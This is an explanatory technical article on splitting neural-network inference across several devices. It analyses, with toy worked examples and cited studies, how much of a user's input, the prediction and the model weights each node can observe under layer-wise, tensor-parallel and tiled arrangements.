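# Splitting a neural network's inference across several devices: what each node can observe

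## Running one network on several devices

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a prediction by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with weights, which are numbers fixed during training, and passes the result, called its activation, to the next layer. A forward pass is one run from input to prediction, and inference is the use of a trained network to make predictions.

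In distributed inference, several machines, called nodes, share the forward pass that a single machine usually performs. Each node holds part of the network and some data from a person who may have no reason to trust the node's owner. How much the owner can learn or disrupt through that node depends largely on how the engineers split the network.

### What happens in a forward pass

For the simplest kind of layer the arithmetic fits on one line. Call the input a₀. Layer i then computes

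aᵢ = φᵢ(aᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is a grid of weights, bᵢ is a list of constants (the biases), and φᵢ is a simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The weights and biases are the layer's parameters. Each column of Wᵢ produces one number of the output independently of the other columns, so several machines can work on one layer at the same time. In a network that classifies pictures, the last layer gives each class a score, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

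Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers and are therefore called convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, across the picture. Each filter produces a two-dimensional grid of responses, called a feature map or channel. MobileNet, a compact image classifier, takes in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers. *A Security Analysis of CNN Partitioning Strategies for Distributed Inference* (Mehrafrooz, Siyadatzadeh and colleagues, 2026) divides a version of MobileNet among devices. In that version, the activation at layer 2 has 32 feature maps of 112 by 112, or 401,408 numbers, well over twice as many as the picture itself. By layer 72 there are 512 maps of 14 by 14, or about 100,000 numbers. The early maps still contain edges and textures from the picture, while the late ones are more abstract.

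Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Their layers are grouped into transformer blocks, which all have the same structure. Generating text normally takes one forward pass for each new token.

### Why people divide the work

Peccia and Bringmann (2024) reviewed 112 papers on the subject in *Embedded Distributed Inference of Deep Neural Networks* and named two limits that can rule out a single device. The network cannot run at all if its parameters and activations don't fit in the device's memory. Even if they fit, one pass may take far too long. Some systems also use several devices because their sensors are far apart, and running the first layers beside each sensor reduces the raw data that has to be sent.

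Microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers inside appliances and sensors, have very little memory. Lu, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Split CNN Inference on Networked Microcontrollers*, ran MobileNetV2 on up to eight boards with one megabyte of working memory each. The network needs several megabytes at its peak, so no board could run it alone. Assigning whole layers to different boards might not have worked, because even one layer can exceed a microcontroller's memory. The group therefore split individual layers across boards, and three boards were enough to run the network. In their scaling test, a pass took about 43 seconds on three boards and 57 on eight, because the extra communication between boards took more time than sharing the arithmetic saved.

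Large language models have the same problem at another scale. In 2023, the best open models had more than 50 billion parameters and needed hardware that most researchers could not get. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes Petals, a system that pools the idle computers of research groups and volunteers. A user loads part of a model and joins a network of people who serve the other parts. According to the project's page, BigScience's *Petals*, the system runs Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) at up to six tokens a second.

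People are still building systems based on this idea. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes BloomBee, a faster system of the same type. In one of the paper's measurements with Petals, graphics cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania each ran twenty layers of a single model. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) presents software that can run a model on one machine or split it across several. *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised* (Belshaw and Watson, 2026) is an amateur plan to run one model on a roomful of computers that the participants already use.

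*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys such systems and notes that privacy is seldom their main purpose. The Petals documentation, in a copy on The Mail Archive, warns that people serving a model's layers could technically recover the input, and advises anyone with sensitive data to use only a private group of trusted hosts.

### Where to cut

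In layer-wise splitting, each node holds one or more whole consecutive layers. The first node computes a₁ up to some aₖ and sends aₖ to the second, which continues from there. Often there is only one cut, and the user's device runs the first layers while a server runs the rest. *SplitLLM* (Mudvari, Jiang and Tassiulas, 2024) describes a method that can cut a language model in several places and share the layers between a client's device and a server.

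Across-the-layer splitting divides every layer among the nodes. A node might hold some columns of each Wᵢ, or some filters of each convolutional layer, and compute the matching portion of the activation. The next layer generally needs portions from several nodes, so these must be merged between layers. In the microcontroller system of Lu and colleagues, a coordinator collects the partial results and sends each worker what it needs next. No worker stores the full weights or the full activation of any layer.

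The available network connection often determines how a model is split. Layer-wise splitting needs one transfer at each boundary between nodes. Across-the-layer splitting of a language model needs an exchange among all nodes inside every transformer block, which Chen and colleagues consider unworkable over the internet. BloomBee combines the two methods by assigning whole blocks to each node and, where a node has several graphics cards, splitting each layer across them. A volunteer in such a network therefore holds complete layers, whereas a worker in the microcontroller system holds slices of layers.

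In another arrangement, input tiling, every device stores a full copy of the model and processes one tile of the image. *Pervasive AI for IoT applications* (2021), a survey of distributed methods for small devices, describes a similar method called spatial splitting, in which each device applies all the filters of a layer to one region. The region has to include a margin from neighbouring regions, because a filter at the border needs the pixels on the other side.

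Tiling reverses what a node receives, giving it a fragment of the private picture and every parameter of the model. Mehrafrooz and colleagues found tiling the least vulnerable of the three arrangements, but their attacker was trying to recover the picture and had no access to the devices' contents. Tiling looks worse when the model itself is the target. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied apps that put an identical network on every customer's phone. Anyone who extracts one copy has the parameters of all of them and can use that copy to prepare inputs that fool the others. Tiling shares this weakness wherever the copies are identical.

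Papers disagree on the names for these arrangements. Mehrafrooz and colleagues (2025) call layer-wise splitting "vertical" and across-the-layer splitting "horizontal", as does *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Peccia and Bringmann use the two words the other way round, as does *Packet-Loss-Tolerant Split Inference for Delay-Sensitive Deep Learning in Lossy Wireless Networks* (Itahara, Nishio and Yamamoto, 2021). A reader who assumes "vertical" means the same thing in every paper can mistake a finding for its opposite.

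| Source | Whole layers per node | Every layer divided | Input divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrafrooz and colleagues | vertical | horizontal | data partitioning |
| Huang and colleagues | vertical, pipeline parallelism | horizontal, tensor parallelism | – |
| Peccia and Bringmann | horizontal | vertical | – |
| Itahara and colleagues | horizontal | vertical | – |
| *Pervasive AI for IoT applications* | per-layer | per-segment | spatial splitting (a form of per-segment) |
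| Chen and colleagues | pipeline parallelism | tensor model parallelism | – |
| Mudvari and colleagues | layer-wise | – | feature-wise (in training) |

### Who attacks, and for what

The source device is the one that holds the private input and requests the prediction. Threat models generally treat it as trusted, and the other nodes and the links between them as untrusted.

A common assumption is that nodes are honest-but-curious, meaning that each node computes correctly while its operator tries to learn more than the task requires. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) assumes this of both the nearby server and the cloud server in its design. An actively malicious node departs from the protocol, for instance by sending on a false activation. Papers also use these terms loosely. *RL-DistPrivacy* (Baccour, Erbad and colleagues,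 2022) calls all its helper devices malicious but assumes that they all follow the protocol strictly, which makes them honest-but-curious in the usual sense.

What an attacker can observe depends on its position as much as its behavior. A node's view includes everything it holds, receives, computes and sends during one inference, while an eavesdropper on a link gets only the traffic. Mehrafrooz and colleagues consider an attacker who listens on a single link and knows nothing of the network's structure, but can also use the service like any other customer. The attacker can therefore submit chosen pictures, record what crosses the link, and collect matched pairs of inputs and activations. Ordinary encryption of the link would stop this eavesdropper but not a node, which has to decrypt the data before it can compute.

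An attacker may want to recover the input from an activation (an inversion attack), learn the prediction, copy the parameters, or change the prediction. The first three aims can be pursued without interfering, but changing someone else's prediction requires interference somewhere. The attacker need not alter the original image. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (2023) tested ten methods that tamper with the activations travelling between the parts of a divided network.

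Which aim matters depends on what is secret. Petals serves models with openly published weights, so a volunteer could steal only the users' text. A company that puts its own classifier on customers' devices has more reason to worry that someone will steal the parameters.

### What a node knows

*Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) is about the leakage of training data, but its definitions of an attacker's access also apply to inference. An attacker with white-box access has the model's structure and all its parameters, and can compute anything that follows from them, including gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would alter the result. An attacker with black-box access can only submit chosen inputs and read the outputs. An attacker with grey-box access has white-box access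 to some layers, while the others are secret.

A node in a layer-wise system fits the grey-box description well because it has white-box knowledge of its own layers. *Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (2026) describes the participants in a jointly trained network this way, with full access to their own segment and only activations from the others. A node often has less than black-box access to the rest of the network. If it is in the middle of the chain, it receives activations from inputs it did not choose and may never learn the final output, so it cannot query the network unless its operator can also use the service as a customer. The grey-box definition is harder to apply to across-the-layer splitting, because Mazzone and colleagues count exposure in whole layers and a node in such a system holds no whole layer.

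Papers also call attackers of quite different strength "black-box". The helper in Baccour and colleagues knows its own segment, the activation it receives and the general distribution of the data. The eavesdropper in the Leiden work has no segment but has the matched pairs. A success rate against "a black-box attacker" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind is meant.

### The claim

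The case for splitting as a protection is that one node sees too little for either kind of attack to work well.

The argument that splitting a network protects against white-box attacks rests on the parameters each node lacks. To recover an input with gradients, an attacker starts from a guess, runs it through the layers that precede the node, compares the result with the activation the node received, and adjusts the guess to reduce the difference. This requires the parameters of the earlier layers, and Baccour and colleagues conclude that a node without them cannot use the method. Gradient attacks on the prediction typically work by increasing the loss, a measure of the network's error, which an attacker can compute only if the last layer is exposed, according to Mazzone and colleagues. Some defences for single devices also aim to deny attackers white-box access. *Protecting On-Device AI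 Inference* (2026) reviews one that locks a few of the network's scaling constants inside protected hardware to turn a white-box attacker into a black-box one.

Even without the network's parameters, a black-box attacker can train a second network to reconstruct images from activations. The proposed defence gives each node only a few of the feature maps. *DistPrivacy* (2020) reports that spreading the maps over more devices hides the original image better, and Baccour and colleagues argue that no device then has enough data to reconstruct it accurately.

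This second half does not cover layer-wise splitting, where every node after the first receives the full activation. Baccour and colleagues call layer-wise splitting highly vulnerable to inversion. Itahara and colleagues instead consider it safer than dividing every layer among the nodes, because it keeps the raw data on the source device, while dividing every layer sends portions of the data to other nodes. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about which device computes the first layer. Baccour and colleagues assign that layer to the trusted source device, so the helper devices never receive raw pixels. Without that precaution, a node that holds only a small part of the first layer's weights may still receive part or all of the image.

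## What each node sees when whole layers are handed out

In a layer-wise chain, a node's position largely decides what its owner can observe. A network with n layers is a composition of n functions:

f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁

The symbol ∘ means "after". For an input x, the prediction is y = f(x).

Suppose the network has nine layers and three nodes take three each. The source device sends x to the first node, which computes a₁, a₂ and a₃ and sends a₃ to the second. The second node computes a₄, a₅ and a₆ and sends a₆ to the third. The third node computes a₇, a₈ and a₉ and returns a₉, the prediction, to the source device.

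| Node | Input | Prediction | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | x itself | not received | all of layers 1–3 |
| Middle | all of a₃ | not received | all of layers 4–6 |
| Last | all of a₆ | y itself | all of layers 7–9 |

Some systems designed for speed work this way. *Where to Split?* (Masud, Foley and colleagues, 2026) describes ParetoPipe, in which one worker receives the input data and a second worker finishes the computation and returns the prediction. *Privacy-Preserving Hierarchical Model-Distributed Inference* (Jafarian Dehkordi, Keshtkarjahromi and Seferoglu, 2024) adds cryptography to the same kind of chain so that the servers learn nothing about the client's data.

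Without such additions, the first node has the whole secret input x. It doesn't receive the prediction, but if its operator can use the service as a customer, they can submit x again and get the prediction that way.

Using more nodes reduces the number of parameters each one holds but doesn't shrink the activations, so more strangers can try to invert them.

The location of the cut matters too, and engineers who care only about speed may put it very close to the input. Masud and colleagues tried every cut between the 21 blocks of MobileNetV2. On two Raspberry Pis, which are small single-board computers, the network processed the most images per second with the cut after block 3. When a server with a powerful graphics card ran the second part, the best cut was after block 1, so the server received an activation that had passed through only one block. Early cuts had less advantage when the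 connection was slow, because they send the most data.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

A toy two-layer network shows how much depends on the parameters a node lacks. The input is x = (2, 1). Layer 1 has four outputs and no biases, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Layer 2 computes two class scores from those outputs.

| Output | Weights | Calculation | Result |
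|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (1, 0) | ReLU(2) | 2 |
| h₂ | (0, 1) | ReLU(1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 1) | ReLU(2 + 1) | 3 |
| h₄ | (1, −1) | ReLU(2 − 1) | 1 |
| y₁ | (1, 2, 0, 2) | 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 | 6 |
| y₂ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 + 0 + 3 + 0 | 5 |

Node A holds layer 1. It receives x and sends h = (2, 1, 3, 1) to node B. Node B holds layer 2 and computes y = (6, 5) from h, so the network predicts the first class. A never receives y, and B never receives x.

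If B's operator knows the weights of layer 1, they can recover x directly. All four outputs are positive, so ReLU didn't change them. The first output is x₁ = 2 and the second is x₂ = 1. The other two outputs would have been enough on their own, since x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₁ − x₂ = 1 have only one solution.

Without those weights, B can't tell which of many possible inputs produced the four numbers. A first layer with the rows (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1) would produce the same h from x = (1, 2). If every weight in the original layer were half as large, the input (4, 2) would produce it. B can't use its own weights to distinguish these inputs, because those weights act on h and would give y = (6, 5) in every case.

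B's operator may later learn how to decode the activations. Suppose the operator can submit inputs as a customer and knows that layer 1 consists of weighted sums followed by ReLU. The inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2, 0) at node B. Together these determine the first three rows of weights, which are enough to recover the victim's input, (2, 1), from its activations. Deep networks are much harder to work out, but the operator can use matched inputs and activations in the same way.

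### How much information an activation can lose

One might expect a node late in the chain to know less about the input than an early one. Information theory supports a weak version of this. The mutual information between two quantities X and Y measures how much, on average, seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X beforehand, in bits, and H(X | Y) is what remains after someone sees Y. The data-processing inequality, which *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) applies to neural networks, concerns a chain X → Y → Z in which Z depends on X only through Y. In such a chain, Z can't carry more information about X than Y does. For a network's layers, with capital letters for quantities that vary from one input to the next, this gives

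I(X; A₁) ≥ I(X; A₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X; Aₙ)

The inequality also applies within a node. The middle node in the nine-layer example computes a₄, a₅ and a₆ from a₃ and its own weights, so they contain no information about x beyond what is in a₃.

According to *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), the data processing inequality holds whether or not the layers involve randomness. Measurements sometimes appear to contradict it because researchers can only estimate mutual information, and their estimates depend on the width of the layer. In one small network, the estimate was higher for a wide layer than for the narrower layer before it throughout training, although the true value cannot rise from one layer to the next.

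The inequality uses "greater than or equal to", so the loss can be zero. Mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation, which never sends two inputs to the same output. *Are Deep Neural Architectures Losing Information?* (2020) argues that a network loses information about its input if it is not invertible.

Whether the toy network loses information depends on the input. Layer 1 turns (−2, −1) and (−3, −1) into the same activation, (0, 0, 0, 0), so nobody can tell them apart afterwards, even knowing every weight. It loses nothing when both input numbers are positive. Layer 2 then loses a little, because exactly two inputs, the true input (2, 1) and (4/3, 7/3), produce y = (6, 5). An attacker who knew both layers and knew that inputs were whole numbers could rule out (4/3, 7/3) and recover x from the class scores alone.

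*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a much stronger result for language models of the standard design, in which each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. When training starts from random weights, two different prompts give different activations with probability one, even in the vector for the last token alone. This holds after any finite number of ordinary training steps. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

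If every prompt has its own activation, H(X | A) is zero at every depth, and the last block's output identifies the prompt as completely as the first's. The proof assumes smooth functions in place of ReLU and does not cover rounding, which Borzunov and colleagues apply to activations in Petals to halve the traffic. They noticed no effect on the quality of the text, so the rounding can't be relied on to hide much.

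None of this measures how hard the input is to extract. In the toy network, h determines x completely, but B's operator can't find x without learning something about layer 1. Even for an attacker with all the weights, the difficulty varies from layer to layer. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan and Wang (2026) measured how much a small disturbance of a layer's activation distorts a reconstruction of its input. Reconstruction was hard from some layers and easy from others, so the number of layers before a cut doesn't reliably indicate how safe the cut is.

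### Keeping both ends at the source

When a source device and a server split a network at a single point, the server receives only the activation at that point, which *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) calls "smashed data". But the server also computes the prediction. In the language-model version that Fan and Wang studied, it chooses every token of the reply, so it has the whole reply as text.

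The source device can prevent this by keeping the last layer as well as the first. In the nine-layer example, it would compute a₁ and send it out. The workers would run layers 2 to 8 and return a₈, from which the source device would compute y. Every worker would then be a middle node that receives neither x nor y. *LightSplit* (2026) uses the same arrangement for training and calls it "U-shaped" splitting. It writes the network as h ∘ g ∘ f, with f and h on the client and g on the server. During training the server also receives gradients, which ordinary inference doesn't require.

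*DistPrivacy* always has the camera that took the picture compute the first and last layers, but it may move the other layers between devices. Baccour and colleagues likewise keep the last layer at the source to protect the prediction.

For a language model, the source device also has to keep the embedding table, which turns each token into a vector, and the output head, which turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* describes a system that keeps both on a local machine, along with the first two and last two of the 32 transformer blocks in Mistral 7B. A cloud server runs the 28 blocks in between. For each new token, the server receives a vector of 4,096 numbers, about 8 kilobytes, and returns another of the same size.

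The paper's privacy analysis assumes that the server's operator does not have the weights of the local blocks. This assumption is false for an unmodified public model, because anyone can download its weights. The operator is then in the same position as node B with full knowledge of layer 1. For the same reason, the operator can run the last two blocks and the output head to read the next token.

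The paper proposes retraining the local parts so that they differ from the published ones, but cautions that small random changes to the weights would probably not help against an attacker who can collect new examples and train on them. It also suggests keeping more blocks local at both ends, since adding them only at the front would leave the output as exposed as before.

### How Petals divides a language model

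Petals (Borzunov et al.) also leaves both ends of the model with the user, but the client, the program on the user's machine, holds only the input and output embeddings. In BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, these make up less than 3 percent of the weights. Volunteers' servers hold all 70 transformer blocks, with each server holding a consecutive run of them.

To generate text, the client looks up a vector for each token of the prompt and sends the vectors to the first server. Each server runs its own blocks on the vectors it receives and sends the results to the next server, and the last server returns its output to the client. The client uses this output to compute the probabilities for the next token, picks a token, looks up its vector and sends that through the chain again.

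The activation each server receives is a table with one row per token, so the number of rows reveals the length of the prompt. In BLOOM, each row has 14,336 numbers. The first server receives rows straight from the embedding table. That table is public and has 250,880 entries, one for each token in the vocabulary, so the server's operator can match each row to its entry and read the prompt without gradients or training. This is why Petals' developers name the servers with the first blocks as the main danger.

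The operator can read most of the reply in the same way. Every generated token except the last goes back through the chain as input for the next step, even though the table of views separates input from prediction. Keeping the output head on the client therefore hides only the last token from the first server.

Servers further along receive rows that earlier blocks have mixed together. To test how thorough the mixing is, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, ran the sentence "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" through the first layer of GPT-2 and of Llama 3.2, then did the same with "cat" in place of "dog". The rows before the changed word must be identical, since no row depends on later tokens. The row for the changed word differed a great deal and the rows after it differed much less, so after one layer each row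 still mostly reflects its own token.

Luo and colleagues say the Petals client also runs a few of the first blocks, which doesn't match the account by Borzunov and colleagues. If the client ran those blocks, the first server's operator could no longer match rows against the embedding table and would have to reverse the blocks' computations.

A server also accumulates information during a conversation. After the prompt, each step brings only one new row of activations, but the server stores intermediate results (attention keys and values) for all the earlier tokens. The Petals client also keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage so that it can recover if a server drops out. It sends that whole history to the replacement, so a volunteer who joins halfway through a reply receives the rows for all of the text so far. One conversation may therefore expose a complete set of activations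 to several operators at the same stage.

The operator of a later server can obtain matched examples much as node B's operator did. Petals lets one participant run both a client and a server, and the client chooses which servers to use, so the participant can send known text through a chain that includes their own server and record the rows that reach it. With unlimited queries of this kind, Luo and colleagues reconstructed other users' prompts with more than 90 percent accuracy.

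## What each node sees when every layer is divided

Several nodes can share a layer's multiplication by dividing either its outputs or its inputs. If each node computes some of the outputs, every node needs the layer's whole input. If each node handles some of the inputs, it needs only those, but it produces only partial sums, which a device must add up.

### Output splitting

Call the layer's input u and its output v, and number the nodes from 1 to m. In output splitting, node r holds a block of the columns of the weight grid, C⁽ʳ⁾, and computes

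v⁽ʳ⁾ = φ(uC⁽ʳ⁾ + b⁽ʳ⁾)

The merge step only has to join the nodes' results in the right order. Because φ acts on each number separately, each node can apply it to its own results before the merge.

Every node's formula contains all of u. In the toy network, suppose node P holds hidden units 1 and 3 and node Q holds hidden units 2 and 4. The source device sends x = (2, 1) to both. P computes h₁ = 2 and h₃ = 3, and Q computes h₂ = 1 and h₄ = 1. Each node has half of the layer's weights and output, but both have the entire private input.

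The source device can avoid sending x to either node by computing layer 1 itself. But if layer 2 uses output splitting, both nodes receive all of h. P would compute the first class's score, 6, and Q would compute the second's, 5. Neither operator would know which score was higher, but either could work it out from h if they had the other node's weights.

In *Collaborative Execution of Deep Neural Networks on Internet of Things Devices*, Hadidi, Cao and colleagues (2019) timed output splitting and input splitting on two Raspberry Pis, using dense layers, in which every output depends on every input. Output splitting was usually faster, which they attributed to the nodes being able to apply φ locally. An engineer who cares only about speed will therefore often choose output splitting, which gives every node the whole input.

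### Input splitting

In input splitting, node r receives a slice of the input, u⁽ʳ⁾, and holds the matching rows of the weight grid, R⁽ʳ⁾. It computes a contribution to every output:

s⁽ʳ⁾ = u⁽ʳ⁾R⁽ʳ⁾

The merge step adds the contributions and only then applies the activation function:

v = φ(s⁽¹⁾ + … + s⁽ᵐ⁾ + b)

Input splitting works well directly after output splitting because P already has h₁ and h₃. It can multiply them by their weights in layer 2 without waiting for anything from Q.

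| Node | Hidden units | Their weights in layer 2 | Contribution to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | h₁ = 2, h₃ = 3 | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Q | h₂ = 1, h₄ = 1 | (2, 0) and (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Sum | | | (6, 5) |

P's contribution alone is higher for the second class (5) than for the first (2), although the network predicts the first. This depends on which hidden units P holds. If P held units 1 and 2 instead, its contribution would be (4, 2), which is higher for the correct class. Engineers can reassign units this way without changing the network's predictions. In *Affinity-Aware Sharding for Delayed Tensor Parallelism*, de Reynal (2026) reordered the units of two small language models, and the models' output scores changed by no more than 0.0001.

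If layer 1 is also split by inputs, the source device sends x₁ to P and x₂ to Q. P holds the four weights that apply to x₁, which are (1, 0, 1, 1), and Q holds the four that apply to x₂, which are (0, 1, 1, −1).

| Device | Receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P | x₁ = 2 | (2, 0, 2, 2) |
| Q | x₂ = 1 | (0, 1, 1, −1) |
| Merging device | both results | (2, 1, 3, 1) |

If Q applied ReLU before sending its result, the −1 would become 0 and h₄ would be 2 instead of 1. The merging device therefore needs the raw numbers.

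Neither P nor Q has all of x any more, but the device that merges their results sees the full sum and therefore the whole activation of layer 1. In one respect it sees more than node B did in the layer-wise version. B could not distinguish the inputs (−2, −1) and (−3, −1) after ReLU, but the merging device can, because their sums before ReLU are (−2, −1, −3, −1) and (−3, −1, −4, −2).

The merging device may also see each contribution separately. P's contribution is x₁ multiplied by P's weights, so anyone who knows those weights can calculate x₁ from it. A merging device's operator who doesn't know the weights still learns from a single inference that they are in the proportion 1 : 0 : 1 : 1.

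If the merging device sends the sum back, P can subtract its own contribution to get Q's. With more than two nodes, P would get only the total of the others' contributions.

Input splitting moves less data than output splitting when a layer has many more inputs than outputs. For a layer with dᵢ inputs and dₒ outputs divided across m nodes, Hadidi and colleagues count m·dᵢ + dₒ numbers for output splitting and dᵢ + m·dₒ for input splitting. With 8,192 inputs, 512 outputs and two nodes, output splitting moves 16,896 numbers and input splitting moves 9,216.

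### Convolutional layers

Convolutional layers can be split in the same two ways, under different names. In channel splitting, each node holds some complete filters and produces their feature maps, so it needs all the input maps. In filter splitting, each node holds a slice of every filter, receives only the input maps that its slice uses, and produces partial sums for every output map.

Take a layer that reads 32 maps of 112 by 112, the size of an early activation in the MobileNet example, and produces 64 maps of the same size with 3 by 3 filters. If four nodes share it equally, the formulas of Hadidi and colleagues give these figures:

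| | Channel splitting | Filter splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Weights per node | 4,608 of 18,432 | 4,608 of 18,432 |
| Input per node | all 32 maps (401,408 numbers) | 8 maps (100,352 numbers) |
| Output per node | 16 finished maps | partial sums for all 64 maps |
| Merge step | place the maps side by side | add the sums, then apply φ |

Each node holds a quarter of the weights under both filter splitting and channel splitting, so its share of the weights doesn't indicate how much of the input it receives. Filter splitting is more private here, but it moves about 3.6 million numbers in total, compared with 2.4 million for channel splitting.

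Filter splitting gives much less protection at the first layer. A colour photograph has only three input maps, for red, green and blue, and each is a recognisable black-and-white picture. A node that receives one map has only a third of the numbers but may see nearly everything in the scene.

Some convolutional layers need less sharing. In MobileNetV2's depthwise layers, each filter reads a single map, so a node needs only the maps that its own filters read. The microcontroller system of Lu and colleagues works out in advance which inputs each output depends on and sends a worker only those. For a dense layer, a worker still receives the whole activation, though it may not have to store it all at once.

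In that system, workers with faster boards and more memory compute more of the outputs and so hold more of the weights. If the boundary between two workers' outputs falls within a feature map, both workers store the filter for that map.

### Transformers

Tensor parallelism in language models combines output and input splitting. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version that later papers treat as standard. It divides both parts of each transformer block: attention, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

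The feed-forward network has two weight matrices, A and B, with an activation function σ between them. If X is the input, with one row per token, the network computes

Y = σ(XA), Z = YB

With two devices, Shoeybi and colleagues divide A by columns and B by rows:

Y₁ = σ(XA₁), Y₂ = σ(XA₂)

Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂

One device computes Y₁B₁ and the other computes Y₂B₂. P and Q did the same in the toy network, with output splitting in layer 1, input splitting in layer 2 and no exchange in between. Dividing A by rows would require an extra merge before σ. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) reports exactly one merge for each column-then-row pair.

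Attention is easy to divide because it consists of several heads, each with its own weights for relating tokens to one another. Each device computes some of the heads and needs all of X to do it. Attention also ends in a sum, H₁O₁ + H₂O₂, where H₁ and H₂ are the two devices' results and O₁ and O₂ are their rows of the output matrix. A block therefore has two merge steps.

These merges usually use an all-reduce, which adds up the contributions and gives every device a copy of the total. Lamprecht, Karnieli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* that the activations are then identical on all devices. Each device adds the total to its own copy of the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from block to block. Shoeybi and colleagues duplicate this step on every device because that takes less communication than having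 one device do it and send out the result.

Each device thus computes only a slice of the intermediate results, such as Y₁, but it receives the full residual stream twice in every block. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) tested how much of a model's output that stream determines. The experimenters ran two prompts through a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, one asking for the capital of Australia and the other asking which language people speak in France. At each layer in turn, they replaced the second prompt's residual stream with the first's and let the model continue. The output probabilities exactly matched those for the Australia question every time. A device with the full stream therefore has everything the rest of the computation needs except the other devices' weights.

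*Federated Attention* (Deng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes layer-wise splitting of language models as a privacy risk because the activations passed between nodes are essentially encodings of the prompt. The paper does not list tensor parallelism among the privacy risks. But the same objection applies to every node at every layer under tensor parallelism, since the paper describes those nodes as rebuilding the complete activations.

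The model's input and output layers are just as exposed. Shoeybi and colleagues divide the embedding table by vocabulary and use an all-reduce to give every device the full vector for each token. At the output, each device multiplies the full final activation by its part of the table to get exact scores for some of the possible next tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and eight devices, each device would score about 6,300 tokens. An operator who also had the rest of the table could compute the scores for the whole vocabulary.

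### What happens to the parameters

Tensor parallelism divides the parameters among the devices. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for each device's memory during training. With m devices, both tensor parallelism and layer-wise splitting leave each device with about 1/m of the layers' weights. Tensor parallelism also divides the embedding table, which layer-wise splitting leaves whole on a device at the end of the chain.

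Besta and colleagues' formula for tensor parallelism also divides the memory for activations by m. This idealisation leaves out the activations that every device duplicates, including the residual stream. Such an estimate can suggest that a node sees much less than it does.

A system can divide the work among devices and still store all the weights on each one. Hadidi and colleagues loaded all the trained weights onto every Raspberry Pi so that any board could take on any task. The owner of one board would have had the complete model.

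Fully sharded data parallelism has a similar weakness. Each device stores a slice of every weight matrix, but before each layer runs, the devices exchange slices so that all of them have that layer's complete matrix, which they delete afterwards. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* notes that a device holds at most one full matrix at a time. This saves memory, but an operator who copies each matrix before it is deleted ends up with the whole model.

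### Who merges, and who gets the result

How much of the activations a node sees depends mainly on which devices merge the partial results and whether every node receives the full result. Merging on a trusted device does little to limit what nodes see if that device then sends the full result to all of them.

*TPI-LLM* (Li, Guizani and colleagues, 2024) describes a tensor-parallel system for phones, laptops and other small devices. Worker devices send their partial results to the user's machine, which adds them and returns the total. The user's machine also keeps the embedding table and the output head. Li and colleagues argue that workers therefore cannot recover the prompt, even if they reconstruct the embeddings.

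That argument depends on the embedding table being secret, but Li and colleagues tested their system on Llama models, whose tables are public. The user's machine sends every token's embedding to every worker, so each worker's operator can read as much of the conversation as the first server's operator can in Petals. An eight-device TPI-LLM system has seven such workers.

Without a central merging device, the nodes can add up their results among themselves. In a ring, each device passes running totals to its neighbour. Li and colleagues count seven steps for eight devices to compute the total and seven more to distribute it. Each device sees an eighth of one neighbour's contribution separately and the rest only as part of a sum, but all eight finish with the same full activation.

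To prevent any node from seeing a full activation, a trusted device has to merge the nodes' results, keep the total to itself and send each node only the slice it needs. The next layer must then use input splitting, because output splitting would require each node to have the whole activation. In the toy network, the source device would send x₁ to P and x₂ to Q, add up their results, apply ReLU, and send (h₁, h₃) = (2, 3) to P and (h₂, h₄) = (1, 1) to Q. It would then add up their next results to get y. No node would receive all of x, h or y, but every layer would need a round trip to the source device. *DistPrivacy* and *PrivDFS* (2025) also avoid giving any one node the full activation. *PrivDFS* spreads features over servers that it assumes do not collude.

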